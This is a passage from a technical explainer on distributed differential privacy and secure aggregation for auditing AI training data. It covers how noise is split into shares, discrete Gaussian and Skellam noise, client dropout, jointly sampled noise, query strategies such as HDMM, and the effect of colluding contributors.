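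Zhang and Psounis (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, asked whether other contributors' data can ever guarantee privacy in the worst case. Earlier research had found that the average leak shrinks as more contributors join, but some leaks can be much worse than the average. In an example they take from that research, four contributors send updates, and the last quarter of the values is zero for three of them and nonzero for the fourth. That part of the total therefore exposes the fourth contributor's values. The same thing could easily happen in an audit. If only one of the contributing clinics treats a certain rare disease, the total for that disease is the same as that clinic's answer.

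Zhang and Psounis prove that this kind of exposure rules out differential privacy in general. For differential privacy to hold, a change to one record must never push the total in a direction that the other data do not already cover. If the randomness in the updates is Gaussian and covers every direction, the total is differentially private, and the privacy gets stronger with more contributors. Large neural networks usually fail this condition because they have more parameters than training examples. Checking the condition requires looking at the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

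The same researchers tried adding noise only in the directions where the data supplied too little noise of its own. In a test with 50 contributors, this was more accurate than adding ordinary noise while training on small batches, but less accurate than adding ordinary noise while training on all of each contributor's data at every step. They considered the method impractical because it took so much computing. For now, contributors who want a guarantee have to add noise themselves.

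### Splitting the curator's noise into shares

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in *Our Data, Ourselves* that participants generate the noise together, in shares, so that they need no trusted administrator. The simplest way to do this works because the variances of independent random amounts add. A curator would add one normal draw with variance 100 to the medical-records total. If each of the 10,000 contributors instead adds an independent normal draw with variance 0.01 to their own answer, the noise in the total again has variance 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The sum of these draws is also normal, so the noise has exactly the same distribution as the curator's.

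One person's share of the noise is too small to protect them by itself. Suppose Ana's answer is 1 and her noise is 0.07, so her report is 1.07. Her noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so anyone who saw the report would know that her answer was 1. By the formula for the Gaussian mechanism, the report alone has ρ = 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50, compared with 0.005 for the total. The masks therefore have to hide her report, while the combined noise hides her answer within the total.

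Because the masks rely on encryption, δ must include the chance that someone breaks it, as Capano and colleagues point out, so δ can never be exactly zero. With typical settings this adds about 2⁻¹²⁸, which makes no practical difference.

### Why the noise has to come in whole numbers

A mask hides a report by making every possible masked value equally likely. This is possible with the whole numbers below some modulus, but not with all decimal numbers, so Ana has to convert her 1.07 to a whole number before she can mask it.

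Rounding Ana's noisy report to the nearest whole number would almost always remove the noise. Her noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and would change the rounded report only if it exceeded 0.5 in either direction, which happens about once in 1.7 million draws. In nearly every count, all 10,000 contributors would report their exact answers.

Contributors can avoid this by scaling up their answers first, so that a yes counts as 100 and a no as 0. The noise grows by the same factor, so each contributor draws a whole number with a standard deviation of 10. If Ana draws 7, Ben −4 and Cleo 12, their reports are 107, −4 and 112. With all 10,000 contributors, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 1,000. The server divides the total by 100, which brings the standard deviation back to 10.

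The modulus also has to grow, because the true total can now be as high as 1,000,000 and the noise can push it above that or below zero. A modulus of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, leaves 48,576 spare values. If the server reads the upper half of these spare values as negative numbers, this leaves room for about 24 standard deviations of noise on each side, so a wrap-around will practically never happen. Each report then takes 20 bits before encryption.

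With a modulus of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, the 1,200 yes answers would add up to 120,000 and wrap around to 54,464, so the server would announce about 545. Wrapping around does not weaken privacy, because it only changes a sum that already contains the noise, but it can make the total badly wrong without any sign of an error.

### The distributed discrete Gaussian

The contributors also need a distribution that produces whole numbers and a proof that the total is private. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, provide both. The discrete Gaussian gives each whole number x a probability proportional to

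e^(−x²/2σ²).

The discrete Gaussian is the normal curve evaluated only at whole numbers. Unlike normal draws, two discrete Gaussian draws do not add up to another discrete Gaussian. Some earlier work overlooked this. Other work avoided the problem by having all contributors generate the same noise from a shared secret, but then any one of them could tell the server what the noise was.

Kairouz and colleagues prove that the sum is extremely close to a discrete Gaussian, provided that the individual draws are not too small. For two draws with σ² = 3, the two distributions give every outcome the same probability to within about one part in a trillion. Their guarantee for the total contains a correction for the difference. In terms of ρ, one form of it is

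ρ = Δ²/(2nσ²) + τd/4, where τ = 10 · Σ e^(−2π²σ²k/(k+1)), summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

Here n is the number of contributors who actually add their noise, σ is the scale of each one's noise, and d is the number of values in a report. The first term is the usual one for Gaussian noise with variance nσ². The second, which contains τ, is needed because the total noise is a sum of discrete Gaussians. In the example, Δ is 100, n is 10,000, σ is 10 and d is 1, so the first term is 0.005 and the second is less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

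The correction matters if contributors scale their answers up too little. The table applies the formula to the same count, again with noise of 10 contributors in the final total.

| A yes counts as | Each contributor's σ | Bits per report | Proven ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 14 | none |
| 5 | 0.5 | 16 | about 180 |
| 10 | 1 | 17 | 0.0052 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.005 |

With σ = 0.1, nearly every noise draw is zero and the proof does not apply. With σ = 0.5, the proof applies, but the privacy guarantee is too weak to be useful. One more bit per report brings ρ to within 4% of the curator's value.

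Some answers are not whole numbers. A contributor might report the share of their records that is medical as 0.423. Scaling by 100 gives 42.3, which Kairouz and colleagues would round to 43 with 30% probability and to 42 with 70% probability. The rounded value is correct on average, so the rounding errors tend to cancel in the total.

Long reports need preparation that yes-or-no answers to a single question don't. Each contributor first shrinks a report that exceeds a set overall size, because the noise can only cover a limited sensitivity. A value much larger than the rest could still cause a wrap-around, so the contributor mixes the values with a reversible transformation that spreads large values over all positions. The contributor then rounds the values, and if rounding makes the report too large, rounds again with new random choices. The server reverses the mixing and scaling at the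 end.

Kairouz and colleagues compared the method with a trusted curator who adds ordinary Gaussian noise. In tests where up to 20,000 simulated contributors each held a list of random values, 16 bits per value were enough to come close to the curator's accuracy in the settings of interest. They also trained a model to recognise handwriting and another to predict the next word in posts from Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. Both matched the curator's accuracy when the reports had enough bits. In the word-prediction test, when the researchers made the range wide enough for three standard deviations, 12 bits did as well as more bits at low noise, but accuracy was slightly below the curator's. Widening the range to four standard deviations closed the gap at higher bit widths but made 12 bits worse, because the same number of values had to cover a wider range, which made the rounding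 coarser.

### Noise that keeps its form

The Skellam distribution needs no correction for sums. To draw from it, a contributor takes two numbers from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many random events happen in a fixed period, and subtracts one from the other. In the example, both Poisson distributions have a mean of 50, so the difference has a variance of 100, like the discrete Gaussian with σ = 10. The sum of Poisson numbers is also a Poisson number, so the total noise from all 10,000 contributors is the difference between two Poisson numbers with a mean of 500,000 each, which is again a Skellam draw.

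Capano and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, call Skellam the preferred choice for noise shares. It matches the accuracy of ordinary Gaussian noise with 16-bit numbers, while the discrete Gaussian can take up to 40% longer to sample. They also cite a case with 10,000 contributors and σ = 0.5 in which the privacy bound for the discrete Gaussian is a million times larger than for Skellam. The table above shows the discrete Gaussian's guarantee breaking down in that setting. At σ = 10 the correction is negligible, so for a count with 20-bit reports the choice depends on speed and available software.

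Contributors can also add shares of other noise distributions. If each adds the difference between two draws from a gamma distribution with suitable settings, the total has Laplace noise, the kind a curator would add with a standard deviation of 2.7 at ε = 0.53. An older design builds binomial noise from coin flips. However, Kairouz and colleagues explain that its privacy loss has a small chance of being infinite, so the design has no finite ρ and does not fit the accounting for repeated queries.

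The encryption itself can also supply the noise. In *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Stevens, Skalka and colleagues (2021) hide each report by adding a mask of the form As + e. A is a public table of numbers, s is the contributor's short secret, and e is a list of small random errors that make the secret infeasible to find. The contributors jointly reveal only the sum of their secrets. The server multiplies this sum by A and subtracts the result from the sum of the masked reports, which leaves the true total plus the sum of all the errors. A protocol would normally have to remove these errors, but Stevens and colleagues draw them from a discrete Gaussian of the right size and keep them as the privacy noise. With 500 contributors and 20,000 values per report, the server's work takes a few seconds, compared with several minutes in the 2017 masking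 protocol.

### When contributors take their noise with them

When contributors drop out before reporting, the total has too little noise. If 2,000 of the 10,000 drop out, the variance falls from 100 to 80 and ρ rises from 0.005 to 0.00625. If half drop out, ρ doubles to 0.01, and ε rises from 0.53 to about 0.75 at a δ of one in a million. Contributors who collude with the developer have the same effect, because the developer can subtract the noise they added.

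Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, measured the effect of dropout in federated learning. They took 100 users with unstable connections from records of 136,000 mobile devices and simulated 150 rounds of training with 16 of them per round. At least 20% of the participating users dropped out in every round, and more than 50% did in nearly half of the rounds. Training was meant to use a privacy budget of ε = 6 but used 8.6. Stopping when the budget ran out ended training at round 86 and cut the model's performance by over 29%.

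The server cannot repair this by adding the missing noise afterwards, because by then it has seen the total without it. The contributors have to add enough from the start. If they want full protection with up to s dropouts, each needs a variance of

100/(10,000 − s).

To allow for 2,000 dropouts, each contributor would add noise with a variance of 0.0125 instead of 0.01. If everyone then stays, the total noise has a variance of 125 and a standard deviation of 11.2. Allowing for 5,000 dropouts would raise the standard deviation to at most 14.1. The 2017 masking protocol limits how many dropouts the noise must cover. With a threshold of 6,667, the server gets no total if fewer contributors remain, so allowing for 3,333 dropouts is enough. The standard deviation is then at most 12.2.

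This extra noise hardly affects a count of 1,200, but it matters in training, where it is added in each of hundreds of rounds and dropout rates vary widely. Jiang and colleagues found that adding enough noise to allow for 80% dropouts in every round noticeably reduced accuracy. They therefore let contributors add too much noise and remove the surplus once it is clear how many stayed.

Their smallest example has four contributors, up to two of whom can drop out, and a target variance of 1. Each contributor adds noise with variance 1/2, made up of three independent pieces with variances 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6.

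| Who is left | Pieces each one removes | Variance each one keeps | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/12 and 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Three | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two | none | 1/2 | 1 |

To remove a piece of noise, a contributor sends the short seed that generated it to the server, which recreates the piece and subtracts it. A seed takes about 20 bytes, regardless of the report's length. Contributors also give each other Shamir shares of their seeds in advance, so the server can remove the surplus noise of someone who drops out after reporting. The server never gets the seeds for the pieces that have to stay.

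The exact version needs one more piece per contributor than the number of dropouts it allows for, so a count of 10,000 contributors that tolerates 2,000 dropouts would need 2,001 pieces from each. An approximate version, with pieces that double in size like the digits of a binary number, would need only 13 and would exceed the target variance by at most about one part in 8,000. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, with dropout rates of up to 40%, the exact version kept ε at 6, while ε rose above 8 with ordinary noise shares. The exact version reduced accuracy by at most 0.9% and made a training round up to 49% longer before other speed improvements to the system.

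The scheme relies on the server to report honestly who dropped out. Suppose two of the four contributors are gone, but the server tells the other two that everyone is still there. They hand over the seeds for the pieces with variances 1/12 and 1/6, and the server can then remove those pieces, leaving the total with half the noise it should have. Jiang and colleagues assume a server that follows the protocol, and leave protection against a dishonest one to future work. Adding more noise at the start doesn't depend on such a report, so it is safer for a single count.

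### One noise value that nobody knows

When several servers hold shares of the total, they can add noise to it before anyone learns the result, so contributors do not need to add any. The noise then does not depend on how many contributors stayed. But no server that sees the published total may know the noise, because that server could subtract it and recover the exact total.

The most efficient arrangement is to let an outside party draw the noise and send it to the servers in encrypted form. That party must never see the published total, so an auditor who wants the result cannot draw the noise. In a variation that requires less trust, one server encrypts a long list of possible noise values, the servers shuffle the list, and they add whichever value comes first. The server that made the list can then only guess which value they used. A longer list makes guessing harder but takes more computing.

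The servers can also draw the noise jointly, with a protocol that computes on secret shares. Each server first contributes random bits, and the protocol combines them so that the result is random as long as one server chose its bits honestly. A standard formula, the Box–Muller method, turns two evenly distributed random numbers u and v into a normal one:

√(−2 ln u) · cos(2πv).

The servers carry out this calculation without seeing u, v or the result. Each server gets a share of the noise, which it adds to its share of the total. A computer can do the calculation almost instantly on ordinary numbers, but on shares the logarithm and cosine take many steps, and the servers have to exchange messages throughout. Capano and colleagues measured how long this takes over a wide-area network.

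| Seconds to sample the noise | Laplace | Gaussian | Discrete Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three servers, semi-honest, at least two honest | 6 | 19 | 233 |
| Three servers, possibly malicious, at least two honest | 7 | 19 | 262 |
| Two servers, one possibly malicious | 35 | 107 | 1,638 |

The discrete Gaussian is slow because the usual sampling method proposes a value, accepts or rejects it at random, and tries again after a rejection. The number of tries can reveal something about the noise, so the servers must always run enough rounds to make failure very unlikely, even if an early try succeeds. Skellam noise, the best choice for contributors, is the slowest for the servers to generate. It took about 20 minutes even on a local network, where the other methods ran roughly ten times faster than in the table.

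These delays are a serious problem in federated learning. In tests by Capano and colleagues, drawing Gaussian noise jointly made training nearly ten times slower. But an auditor who needs only one total can wait 19 seconds, or even the 107 seconds that two servers need if one of them may be malicious.

Two servers can also use a much simpler method, in which each draws the full noise, with variance 100, and adds it to its own share of the total. Either server can subtract its own noise from the published figure, but the other server's noise remains and is enough for ρ = 0.005. The noise in the published total has a variance of 200, so its standard deviation is 14 instead of 10. When Capano and colleagues trained models on two servers this way, accuracy was at most one percentage point lower than with jointly drawn noise.

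## Which facts about training data can be collected this way, and how accurately?

Secure aggregation only adds numbers. A developer can therefore use it to learn a fact about the training data only if each contributor can compute a number, or a list of numbers, from their own data alone, and the sum of those numbers gives the answer.

### Facts that are sums

A count of yes answers is already a sum. An average takes two sums. For example, if contributors report how many medical records they hold and how many records they hold in all, the developer can divide the first total by the second. If contributors also report the squares of their figures, the developer can calculate the variance. *Federated Experiment Design under Distributed Differential Privacy* uses means and variances collected this way to estimate the average effect of a change in A/B tests, where a company shows two versions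 of a product to different users. The privacy budget has to cover both the mean and the variance, and the confidence intervals have to account for the noise.

For a histogram, each contributor sends a list with one place for every category, with a 1 in the place that applies and a 0 everywhere else. If the places stand for English, Spanish and Swahili, a contributor with mostly Spanish text sends 0, 1, 0. The sum of the lists shows how many contributors work mainly in each language. Lists for source or licence work the same way. *Towards Sparse Federated Analytics* (Bagdasaryan, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) uses such lists to map where people are in a city, with one place for each square of a grid. Its privacy definition compares the data with and without one person, which changes a single place in the sum by 1. Under that definition, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 in every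 place gives a total privacy loss of ρ = 0.005, the same as for one count, however many categories there are. If the definition instead compares two different answers from the same person, two places change and the same noise gives ρ = 0.01.

Contributors with data in several languages can change several places. If each may name up to five languages, the sensitivity is √5, and the standard deviation of the noise at ρ = 0.005 rises to 22. Some such cap is always necessary. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google uses to collect statistics from phones, and discusses how to choose the cap. A cap that is too low cuts off real data and biases the totals, while one that is too high adds unnecessary noise. Because the analyst cannot look at the data to decide, Google's system uses a random part of the uploads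 to privately estimate the 83rd percentile of what people contribute, then applies that as the cap when it counts the rest.

A cross-tabulation is a histogram with one entry for every combination of categories. With 50 languages, 20 sources and 10 licences, it has 10,000 entries. The developer can also locate the median number of records per contributor by counting how many contributors hold at most 10 records, at most 100, at most 1,000 and so on. The median lies in the range where the count passes half the contributors.

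Many other statistics can also be computed from sums. Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues (2019) note in *Private Aggregation from Fewer Anonymous Messages* that a sum is enough for any "statistical query", meaning the average of some function with values between 0 and 1. A sum is also enough for linear sketches, compressed summaries that can be added together. One of them, the count–min sketch, helps when a list would be too long to send. Suppose the developer wants to know how many contributors used each of a million websites. A fixed rule assigns every website to one of a few thousand places in a shorter list, so several websites share each place. Each contributor counts how many of the websites they used fall in each place, then repeats this with a few other rules. After the lists are summed, the developer finds the website's total under each rule and takes the smallest, because before noise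 is added, sharing a place can only make the total too high.

Duplicates are harder to count. If Ana and Ben each hold 500 articles, their total is 1,000 whether they hold the same articles or different ones. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes this limit in a database system that first totals each user's data. The per-user totals do not contain enough information to count distinct items that several users hold. A histogram with a separate count for every known article would in principle show the overlap, but an article that only Ana and Ben hold would have a count of 2, which noise of 10 would hide.

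### Asking many questions at once

Fifty yes-or-no questions at ρ = 0.005 each have a combined ρ of 0.25. At a δ of one in a million, this converts to an ε of about 4, compared with 0.53 for a single question. In the worst case, an observer's suspicion about one contributor could then rise from 10% to about 85%, compared with 16% after a single question. The developer could instead limit all fifty questions to a combined ρ of 0.005, but each total would then have a standard deviation of 71.

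When questions overlap, a better choice of what to measure can avoid much of this noise. Suppose each contributor reports the year of their oldest record, one of 16 possible years, and an auditor wants a count for every span of consecutive years. There are 136 spans, and 72 of them include the eighth year. One contributor can therefore change 72 answers by 1 each, which gives a sensitivity of √72 and requires noise with a standard deviation of 85 in every answer. If the auditor measures only the 16 single-year counts, one contributor changes one count, and a standard deviation of 10 is enough. Adding the counts in a span also adds their noise, but the standard deviation for the longest span is still only 40, and the typical error over all 136 spans is about 24.

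McKenna, Miklau and colleagues (2021) automate this choice in *HDMM*, short for High-Dimensional Matrix Mechanism. Their method assumes a trusted curator. The curator writes the data as a vector x, which gives the number of people in each possible cell, and the questions as a matrix W with one row per question. The exact answers are then Wx. The curator chooses a different set of questions, the strategy matrix A, adds noise to Ax, and works out the answers to the original questions from the result. The expected total squared error is proportional to

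‖A‖² · ‖WA⁺‖²_F.

‖A‖ is the sensitivity of the strategy. A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which converts the measurements back into estimates for the cells. The second factor is the sum of the squares of the entries in WA⁺, and it measures how much the noise grows when the curator combines the measurements. For the 16 single-year counts, the first factor is 1 and the second is 816, an average of 6 for each of the 136 answers, so the typical error is 10 × √6, or about 24. The algorithm searches for a strategy that makes the product of the two factors small. A lower bound that McKenna and colleagues use implies that no strategy could bring the typical error in this example below about 17.

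Sedimo and colleagues, whose protocol *Distributed HDMM* the first section introduced, removed the curator. Multiplying everyone's data by A and then adding gives the same result as adding first and then multiplying, so each contributor can do their own part:

1. The server works out the strategy matrix from the questions and sends it to everyone.
2. Each contributor writes their own data as a vector and multiplies it by the matrix.
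3. They scale up the results, by 1,000 in the tests, drop the fractions, and add a share of discrete Gaussian noise that is slightly larger than necessary, to allow for corrupt contributors.
4. The contributors and the server run the sparse-pairing protocol of Bell and colleagues, which gives the server the noisy sum.
5. The server scales the sum back down and calculates the answers to the original questions.

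A malicious server could make the answers useless by sending out a bad matrix, but this would not weaken privacy. Contributors calculate the sensitivity of whatever matrix they receive and set their noise to match.

The speed tests used a set of questions from the 2010 US census. McKenna and colleagues' version has 4,151 questions, such as how many Hispanic men over 18 there are, and covers 500,480 possible combinations of age, sex, race, ethnicity and position in the household. Sedimo and colleagues simulated all the contributors on one machine, with no limit on network speed.

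| Contributors | Total time, semi-honest | Total time, malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 1,000 | 4.4 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| 3,000 | 8.3 seconds | 41.8 seconds |

In the largest run of the malicious version, each contributor computed for 2.4 seconds and exchanged about 450 kilobytes, while the server handled 1.3 gigabytes. The server's connection speed affected performance, but the contributors' speeds made almost no difference. According to the paper, the protocol should suit tens of thousands of contributors, but the malicious version took five times as long when the number of contributors tripled. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 contributors would take about four minutes, which would hardly matter in an audit.

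The accuracy tests used 1,000 contributors and values of ε from 1 to 5. Besides the census questions, they covered cross-tabulations of pairs of attributes from Adult, a standard research dataset of personal income records. The protocol was nearly as accurate as a curator and far more accurate than the local model. The shuffle model, in which a third party mixes up the messages so that nobody can tell who sent which, was more accurate than the local model, but its error was roughly ten times that of *Distributed HDMM*.

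Some answers are too noisy to be useful even when their error matches a curator's. With 1,000 people spread over 500,480 combinations, almost every combination is empty, and a curator's noise would hide the few occupied ones.

### Counts too small to see

If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a true count below about 30 is hard to tell from zero. An auditor has to choose a threshold above which a noisy total counts as a finding. An empty category will exceed a threshold of 20 about 2.3% of the time. That is acceptable for one question, but 100,000 empty categories would produce about 2,300 false findings. The largest noise value across that many categories is typically around 44, so the threshold would have to be about 45.

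| True count | Chance of exceeding 20 | Chance of exceeding 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 16% | 0.02% |
| 30 | 84% | 7% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 69% |
| 70 | nearly 100% | 99.4% |

A long list therefore makes small categories harder to find, even though the noise in each count stays the same. It also leaves fewer contributors in each category. If 10,000 people each choose one of 100,000 categories, the average count is 0.1.

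Bagdasaryan and colleagues had this problem with their maps, because a fine grid left too few people in each square. They start with large squares and use a small part of the privacy budget for a rough count. Wherever the count is more than twice the standard deviation of the noise they expect in the next round, they divide the square into four and count again. Where the count is too low, they can merge squares back together. A developer could do the same with topics, starting with medicine and splitting it into cancer, heart disease and so on only if enough contributors hold such data. This saves effort on empty categories, but it gives no separate count for a rare topic within a broader one.

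Adding contributors makes rare material easier to detect if the number of contributors who hold it grows in proportion. Suppose 3 contributors in 10,000 hold instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 hides them. Among a million contributors there would be 300, which stands out from the same noise. But secure aggregation often runs in separate groups, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the noise of the groups adds up. If each of a hundred groups of 10,000 has noise with a standard deviation of 10, the total has a standard deviation of 100. The 300 contributors are then only three standard deviations above zero.

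An auditor who has only the 10,000 could ask one question about a list of hazardous topics. If 200 topics each have two different holders, the total is 400, which is easy to detect, although the auditor does not learn which topics they are. Reducing the noise to a standard deviation of 1 would make a count of 3 fairly visible, but it would weaken the privacy guarantee to ρ = 0.5, or an ε of about 5.8.

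Differential privacy is designed to hide whether any one contributor said yes, so a better protocol cannot remove the conflict between privacy and detecting a single yes. At ε = 0.53, one contributor's answer can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.7. An alarm that goes off 90% of the time when exactly one contributor holds the material must therefore also go off at least 53% of the time when nobody does. Private totals can still set an upper limit on how many contributors said yes. If the noisy total is 5, the auditor can be fairly sure that the true number is below about 25, since 25 yes answers would produce a total that low only about 2% of the time. Finding the one contributor who holds something illegal requires inspecting individual datasets.

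### From text to categories

Contributors' lists can be added only if the contributors agree in advance what each position means, so a developer can't add up 10,000 written descriptions of what people's data contain. Google's analysis of its Recorder app, published in October 2025, shows one way to make text countable.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google studied what people record with Recorder, a transcription app on its Pixel phones. Phones whose owners have agreed to help improve the app encrypt some of their transcripts and upload them to Google's servers. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, assigns each transcript to a topic, such as notes to self, reminders or business meetings. The model runs inside hardware designed to keep Google from seeing the data. A program counts the transcripts in each topic and adds noise, and only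 the noisy histogram leaves the hardware. Google published the result, at ε = 1, as a chart of rectangles sized by each topic's relative frequency.

In an example from Tandon's June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a voice note about an insurance claim, containing a name, a policy number and a phone number, becomes the single label "Reminder". In the same example, reminders and business meetings are common enough to publish, but alien encounters are not. Each batch can contain up to roughly 100,000 inputs. The developers can change the question, for example to whether the user is frustrated, without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the noise protects the histogram whatever question the model answers.

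Contributors to an audit could run such a model on their own machines and send the resulting categories through secure aggregation. Cheu and colleagues rejected this for phones, which can run only small models and would slow down. A clinic or publisher with proper servers might do this more easily. The model's mistakes would matter more than the noise. If it wrongly finds medical records in 1% of 10,000 datasets, the count could include as many as 100 false yes answers, ten times the standard deviation of the noise. For rare harmful content, this error could be much larger than the true count.

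Google's system can also count categories that nobody listed beforehand, because the program inside the hardware can read the labels. However, publishing an unusual label could expose the one person it applies to, even with a noisy count. The program therefore withholds labels with low counts. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the limit in *SHIP*, for the case where each person contributes one label:

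τ = 1 + σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal draw exceeds with probability δ. With σ = 10 and δ at one in a million, τ is about 48.5, so an unlisted topic needs around 50 contributors before it has an even chance of appearing. Ordinary secure aggregation cannot report such a topic, however many contributors hold it, because its lists have no entry for it.

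Chen and colleagues compared categories listed in advance with categories found in the data, using 838,000 real chatbot conversations. An AI agent had to answer questions about the conversations using only the private statistics. At ε = 1, it got 35% right with the listed categories and 45% with those found in the data. It got 63% right with the researchers' own method, SHIP, which finds the common categories in the data, has a language model suggest the missing ones, and arranges them all in levels from broad to narrow. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison may favour SHIP, because they also used three levels of categories to produce the correct answers. SHIP did badly at reporting the full order in which topics came up in a conversation. Long sequences disappeared because each exact sequence was rare, even when the topics in it were common.

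Some findings are too open-ended for a fixed set of categories. *Urania* (2025) groups similar conversations with a differentially private clustering algorithm and has a language model describe each group. Google researchers used it in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) to study what people do with an image generator without examining the images. The descriptions are useful for exploring, but they contain few exact figures. In Chen and colleagues' test, only 6% of the questions could be answered correctly from them. The clustering program also needs access to information about each conversation, so it cannot run on a single sum.

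### Protecting a person or an institution

Google's two accounts of its system differ on what ε = 1 protects. Lagzdin and Ramage call it a guarantee for each user, while Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two are equivalent only if nobody uploads more than once for the same count. If one person sends ten transcripts, the guarantee for that person can be as weak as ε = 10. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the program group uploads by person and week.

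This problem is larger for hospitals and publishers, because one report can cover thousands of people. Suppose 200 hospitals each report how many of their patients' records went into a training set, up to a maximum of 3,000.

| What the noise hides | Sensitivity | Standard deviation at ρ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| One patient's record | 1 | 10 patients |
| One hospital's whole report | 3,000 | 30,000 patients |
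| One hospital's yes or no to "Did you supply any records?" | 1 | 10 hospitals |

If the true total is 60,000, the first kind of noise is negligible and the second makes the figure nearly useless. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) discusses hospitals that want all their patients protected as one group, and warns that this makes differential privacy much harder to achieve. A lower maximum would reduce the noise, but large hospitals would report too few patients. The yes-or-no question protects the institution with tolerable error, though with only 200 hospitals, an error of 10 is 5% of them.

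A guarantee that protects each patient's record does little to protect the hospital. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) makes this point about the share of an institution's records that fall into a sensitive class. That share is a property of the whole dataset, so a guarantee about single records does not control it. If the developer knows the totals of the other 199 hospitals, it can work out the last hospital's total to within about 20 patients despite noise of 10. That noise would not protect a hospital that supplied 1,500 records without permission.

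Even the protection for patients depends on how often they appear. *Experiments & Analysis of Privacy-Preserving SQL Query Sanitization Systems* (2025) describes the choice between protecting single records, which takes less noise, and protecting all of one person's records. A patient treated at five hospitals changes the total by 5, which multiplies ρ by 25 and raises ε from 0.53 to about 2.8. The hospitals cannot easily prevent this, because they would have to compare patient lists to find duplicates. *Distributed HDMM* leaves the same choice open. It lets contributors hold several records but uses the sensitivity of one record.

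The unit can also be limited in time, for example to one contributor's data in one month. *DPolicy* (2025) points out that this gives no extra benefit for data that stay the same, and most training data probably change little from month to month. If a developer asks the medical-records question every month for a year, a contributor's total privacy loss is ρ = 0.06, or an ε of about 1.9, whatever the monthly guarantee.

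Whichever unit the developer chooses, results are least accurate for small groups. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy separately for each site and subgroup, because caps and noise can distort figures for small sites and rare populations the most. With noise of 10 patients, a total of 60,000 is accurate to a small fraction of a percent, but a total of 40 for a rare disease could easily come out as 25 or 55.

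## How many contributors must be honest, and what happens when they collude?

Colluding contributors can harm an honest one in three ways, each requiring a different number of colluders. They can rebuild the keys that hide individual reports. They can subtract their own noise from the total, which leaves less noise to protect everyone else. They can also subtract their own answers, so that the remaining total covers fewer people. Because the required numbers differ, the "honest majority" that papers on secure aggregation often assume does not mean that a protocol works with 51% honest contributors and fails with 49%.

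Rebuilding keys only helps someone who has the masked reports, so the server has to take part. Colluders need only the published total for the two subtractions, so a group of contributors could do them without the developer. An intruder who copies the files of 3,000 contributors knows as much as 3,000 colluders, even if none of the contributors agreed to collude.

### Rebuilding the keys

In the masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, with its higher threshold, any 6,667 of 10,000 contributors can rebuild another contributor's secrets. If the server follows the protocol but colludes with 6,666 contributors, it learns nothing about Cleo's report beyond what the total reveals. With one more colluder, it can remove every mask from every contributor's report, including Cleo's. A malicious server needs only 3,334 colluders, because their signatures are enough for it to get two contradictory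 lists of who is present accepted.

After that, only Cleo's own noise share hides Cleo's answer, and one share is far too small to protect anyone. At a δ of one in a million, the report alone has an ε of about 103.

In Willow, the secrecy of individual reports depends on the decryption committee, not on the contributors. At the other extreme, *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) uses encryption that requires every contributor's help to decrypt. No coalition can then read Cleo's report without Cleo's help, but one absent contributor can block the result.

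### Subtracting noise

Colluders can remove noise without breaking any encryption by subtracting their own noise shares from the published total. The other contributors lose as much protection as if the colluders had dropped out. If half collude, ε rises from 0.53 to 0.75. Protection weakens gradually because each additional colluder removes only another ten-thousandth of the noise variance.

Bindschaedler, Rane and colleagues point out in *Achieving Differential Privacy in Secure Multiparty Data Aggregation Protocols on Star Networks* that the usual cryptographic analysis covers only whether colluders can see honest participants' data. Differential privacy also requires that colluders be unable to reduce the noise in the result.

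Malicious contributors can leave out their noise. Stevens and colleagues give the example of half the contributors doing so, which halves the variance just as subtraction does. Everyone who reads the published total then has the more precise figure, whereas subtraction gives it only to the colluders. The omission is also hard to notice, because readers can't tell from a single noisy total how much noise it contains.

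### Subtracting answers

If everyone but Cleo colludes, they can subtract their own answers from an exact total to get Cleo's. Better encryption cannot prevent this, because secure aggregation is meant to reveal the total.

Formal definitions of secrecy can allow a protocol to reveal Cleo's answer to the other 9,999 contributors if they collude. *Multi-Server Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion and Heterogeneous Security Constraints* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires that colluders learn nothing about the protected inputs beyond the sum and what they already hold. It considers only coalitions that leave out at least two contributors, since the requirement is otherwise trivial.

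Smaller coalitions can learn a lot too. Suppose 9,900 contributors collude, and each of the other 100 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of holding a rare kind of data. About 95% of the time, the total for those 100 is zero, which tells the colluders all 100 answers.

Only noise that the colluders don't know protects the honest contributors. The colluders can subtract their own answers and noise from the total, which leaves the sum of the honest contributors' answers and noise. If Cleo is the only honest contributor, that sum is Cleo's own report, and ε is again about 103.

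### How much extra noise covers the colluders

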